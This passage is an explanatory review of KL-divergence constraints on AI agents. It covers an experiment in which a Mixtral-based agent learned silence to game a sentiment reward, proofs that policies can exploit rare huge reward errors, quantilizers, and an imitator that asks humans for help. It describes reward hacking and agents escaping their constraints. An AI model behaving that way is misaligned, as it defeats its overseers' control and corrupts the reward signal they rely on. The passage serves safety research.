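No neural network performs Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model Mixtral-8x7B, without further training, wrote the student's. The agent's reward after each student reply was a sentiment score between 0 and 1 from a separate classifier. Mixtral was also the base model for the KL constraint. The policy network's design limited the total KL divergence over each 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 nats.

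With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a reward of 0.5 because an empty reply counts as neutral. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fits more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it stayed silent less reliably but still used most of its budget moving towards silence. Staying silent used budget mostly in the first few replies, because a base model that has just read several empty turns predicts more of them.

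GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the one from the less optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

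The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, which halved the allowance per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. For this reason, the researchers advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

The agent may have been further from real teachers than from the model of them. Ten nats corresponds to an event with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral learned to predict. This seems plausible, but they didn't measure it.

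The experiment supports the claim that an agent can behave in simple, unhuman ways while diverging little from a base model. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test the claim that behaviour is simple because it is optimal, since silence would be simple whatever the reward. It also covers only one base model and a crude reward, and the failure it produced was harmless. They did three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

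### When the model is too confident

Practical models of demonstrations can also have the opposite fault and understate uncertainty in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studied agents that maximise a task reward while staying close to a model of the expert's actions. In each situation, the model predicts an average action μ₀ and a variance σ₀², which measures how far the expert might depart from that average. When a neural network learned both by maximum likelihood, the variance collapsed towards zero away from the demonstrations, where it should have grown.

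The KL divergence between two Gaussian policies includes the term

```
(μ - μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)
```

where μ is the agent's average action. If the two averages differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats when σ₀² is 0.01 and 125 nats when it is 0.001. The penalty therefore ties the agent most tightly to the model where the model's predictions are mostly guesswork. In a test with the average actions held fixed and only the variance changed, smaller variances slowed learning or prevented it altogether. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 was not enough to solve the problem, and neither was averaging several networks.

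Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. With 25 demonstrations of Adroit's door-opening task, their agent succeeded 90 percent of the time within 100,000 steps. They then gave several models the same average actions and varied only how each model estimated its variance. Taking the average actions succeeds about 80 percent of the time. Agents trained with the neural-network variances reached at most 20 percent success and later got worse, while agents trained with the Gaussian process variances reached nearly 100 percent.

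This remedy makes learning easier by relaxing the constraint wherever the expert left no data, which gives an agent learning to open a simulated door the freedom it needs to explore. But Cohen and colleagues expect a strong agent to escape its constraint in these same situations, so a model with well-judged uncertainty can improve training and still be a poor safeguard.

### When the reward has rare, enormous errors

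A KL penalty can fail even with a perfect base model if the reward it is combined with is sometimes wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true utility plus error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that when the base model's measured rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy reaches the target and stays within the limit.

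The agent achieves this by pursuing an enormous reward on rare occasions. Suppose it gets a reward of at least t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the base model. These rare successes contribute at least 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. The table gives the agent's KL divergence from the base model for a heavy tail, where the base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², and for a light tail, where that probability is e⁻ᵗ.

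| t | How often the agent exceeds t | Cost, heavy tail (nats) | Cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the agent can make the penalty negligible by aiming for a rarer and larger reward. If those rewards are errors, its true utility hardly changes, because it behaves like the base model almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They prove that weakening the penalty instead raises true utility without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper bound.

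They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for language. One scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the other scored random sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The rewards were mostly close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, although one result on random text was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text also found nothing worth exploiting. Using its best result 1 percent of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

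Catastrophic Goodhart therefore doesn't appear to apply to those reward models, and Kwa and colleagues add that training might not find the low-divergence policies anyway. But light tails don't guarantee safety. Gao and colleagues earlier found that optimising a reward model eventually lowers true performance, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the reward model's errors are not independent of true utility.

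The effect can't occur if the reward has an upper limit. The log-likelihood of VIPER's discrete codes can't exceed zero, so the danger comes from whatever reward the designer adds to it. Capping that added reward can cause other problems. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge gains and losses if its designers clipped its profits. A cap also doesn't resolve the problem Cohen and colleagues raise, because their theorem already assumes a utility between 0 and 1.

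### Quantilizers

A KL budget limits the average log-ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base model's, so the ratio can still be enormous for rare events. In the middle row of the last table, the agent makes the extreme rewards 10,000 times as frequent with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. A quantilizer limits the ratio itself. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a safer alternative to maximising expected utility, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the work.

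A quantilizer ranks the actions available to it by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before, so for any hidden cost that is never negative,

```
expected cost of the quantilizer  ≤  (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution
```

If the base distribution causes an accident once in a million runs, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 causes one at most once in 10,000 runs. The designer doesn't have to know what the accident is. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is ln(1/q), but it protects much better than a KL budget of the same size. At 0.08 nats, a quantilizer can make the extreme rewards at most about 1.09 times as frequent.

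The bound has to cover whole runs, because a quantilizer that picks from the better half of the options at each of 100 successive decisions can make a particular run 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as it was under the base distribution. The bound must also use the accident rate of the distribution the quantilizer samples from. Suppose that distribution is a learned model that gives a harmful strategy a probability of 1/1,000. If that strategy scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 will always choose it, even if the trusted agent never would. Quantilizers therefore help against errors in the reward, but they are still vulnerable to errors in the base model, much as a KL penalty is.

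### Imitation without another reward

The simplest way to remove the agent's incentive to look for the base model's errors is to drop the other reward. The penalised objective then becomes −β KL(policy || base), which is highest when the policy matches the base model. If the base model gives a harmful act a probability of 0.001, the agent takes it once in 1,000 times on average, instead of adopting it as its main strategy. The objective must keep the entropy term, because a pure likelihood reward still gives the agent an incentive to search for whatever the model scores as most likely.

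*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) contrasts a KL penalty for a fixed reward with adversarial imitation, which compares the agent with the expert on every reward in a chosen class. If the true reward is in that class, an agent that does as well as the expert on every reward in it also does as well on the true one, so the designer doesn't have to specify the true reward. An agent with a fixed reward lacks this guarantee if the designer chose the wrong reward.

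Staying likely under a model of a trusted agent limits how well a strong agent can perform. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) gives the example of a clinician who prescribes a statin for high cholesterol because other clinicians usually do. That works when the others are following good evidence. If nobody in the profession knows how to treat a disease, copying other clinicians won't reveal a cure, because the objective contains no term for whether patients recover. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) says that imitation cannot surpass the demonstrator, which is slightly too strong, given the chess models that outplayed the people they learned from.

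### Asking for help when uncertain

Cohen and colleagues propose to keep the other reward and change the base model. Their base model, which comes from an earlier paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, retains every explanation of the trusted agent that is still reasonably probable and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those explanations assigns. The leftover probability is the chance of asking the trusted agent what to do. Here is an example with two equally credible explanations of a driver.

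| | Brake | Steer | Accelerate | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Second explanation | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.025 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

An agent that stays close to the ordinary average can decide to accelerate by using 3.7 nats of its budget. The pessimistic imitator gives accelerating zero probability, so an agent that stays close to it can't accelerate under any finite budget. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

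As long as the correct explanation is among those retained, the pessimistic imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the trusted agent does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore also within that budget of the trusted agent, a guarantee that an ordinary base model cannot provide. The designer can lower the threshold for retaining explanations until the correct one is as likely to be retained as desired. But a lower threshold retains more explanations, and the more they disagree, the more often the agent has to ask.

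The requests become rarer over time. The sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, so that probability eventually stays below 1 percent. But people must remain available, and the agent may need them most when something unprecedented happens and there is little time to answer. The method would also hold back an agent capable of good strategies that no person would try. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman" performance from it at best.

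They had no practical version to test in 2024, since the imitator has to compare every computable explanation. They suggest that a set of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but are reluctant to rely on it where a catastrophe is possible. Taking the lowest of the models' probabilities protects the agent only if at least one model rules out the harmful act, and separately trained models can share a mistake, as the five Glow models did with house numbers.
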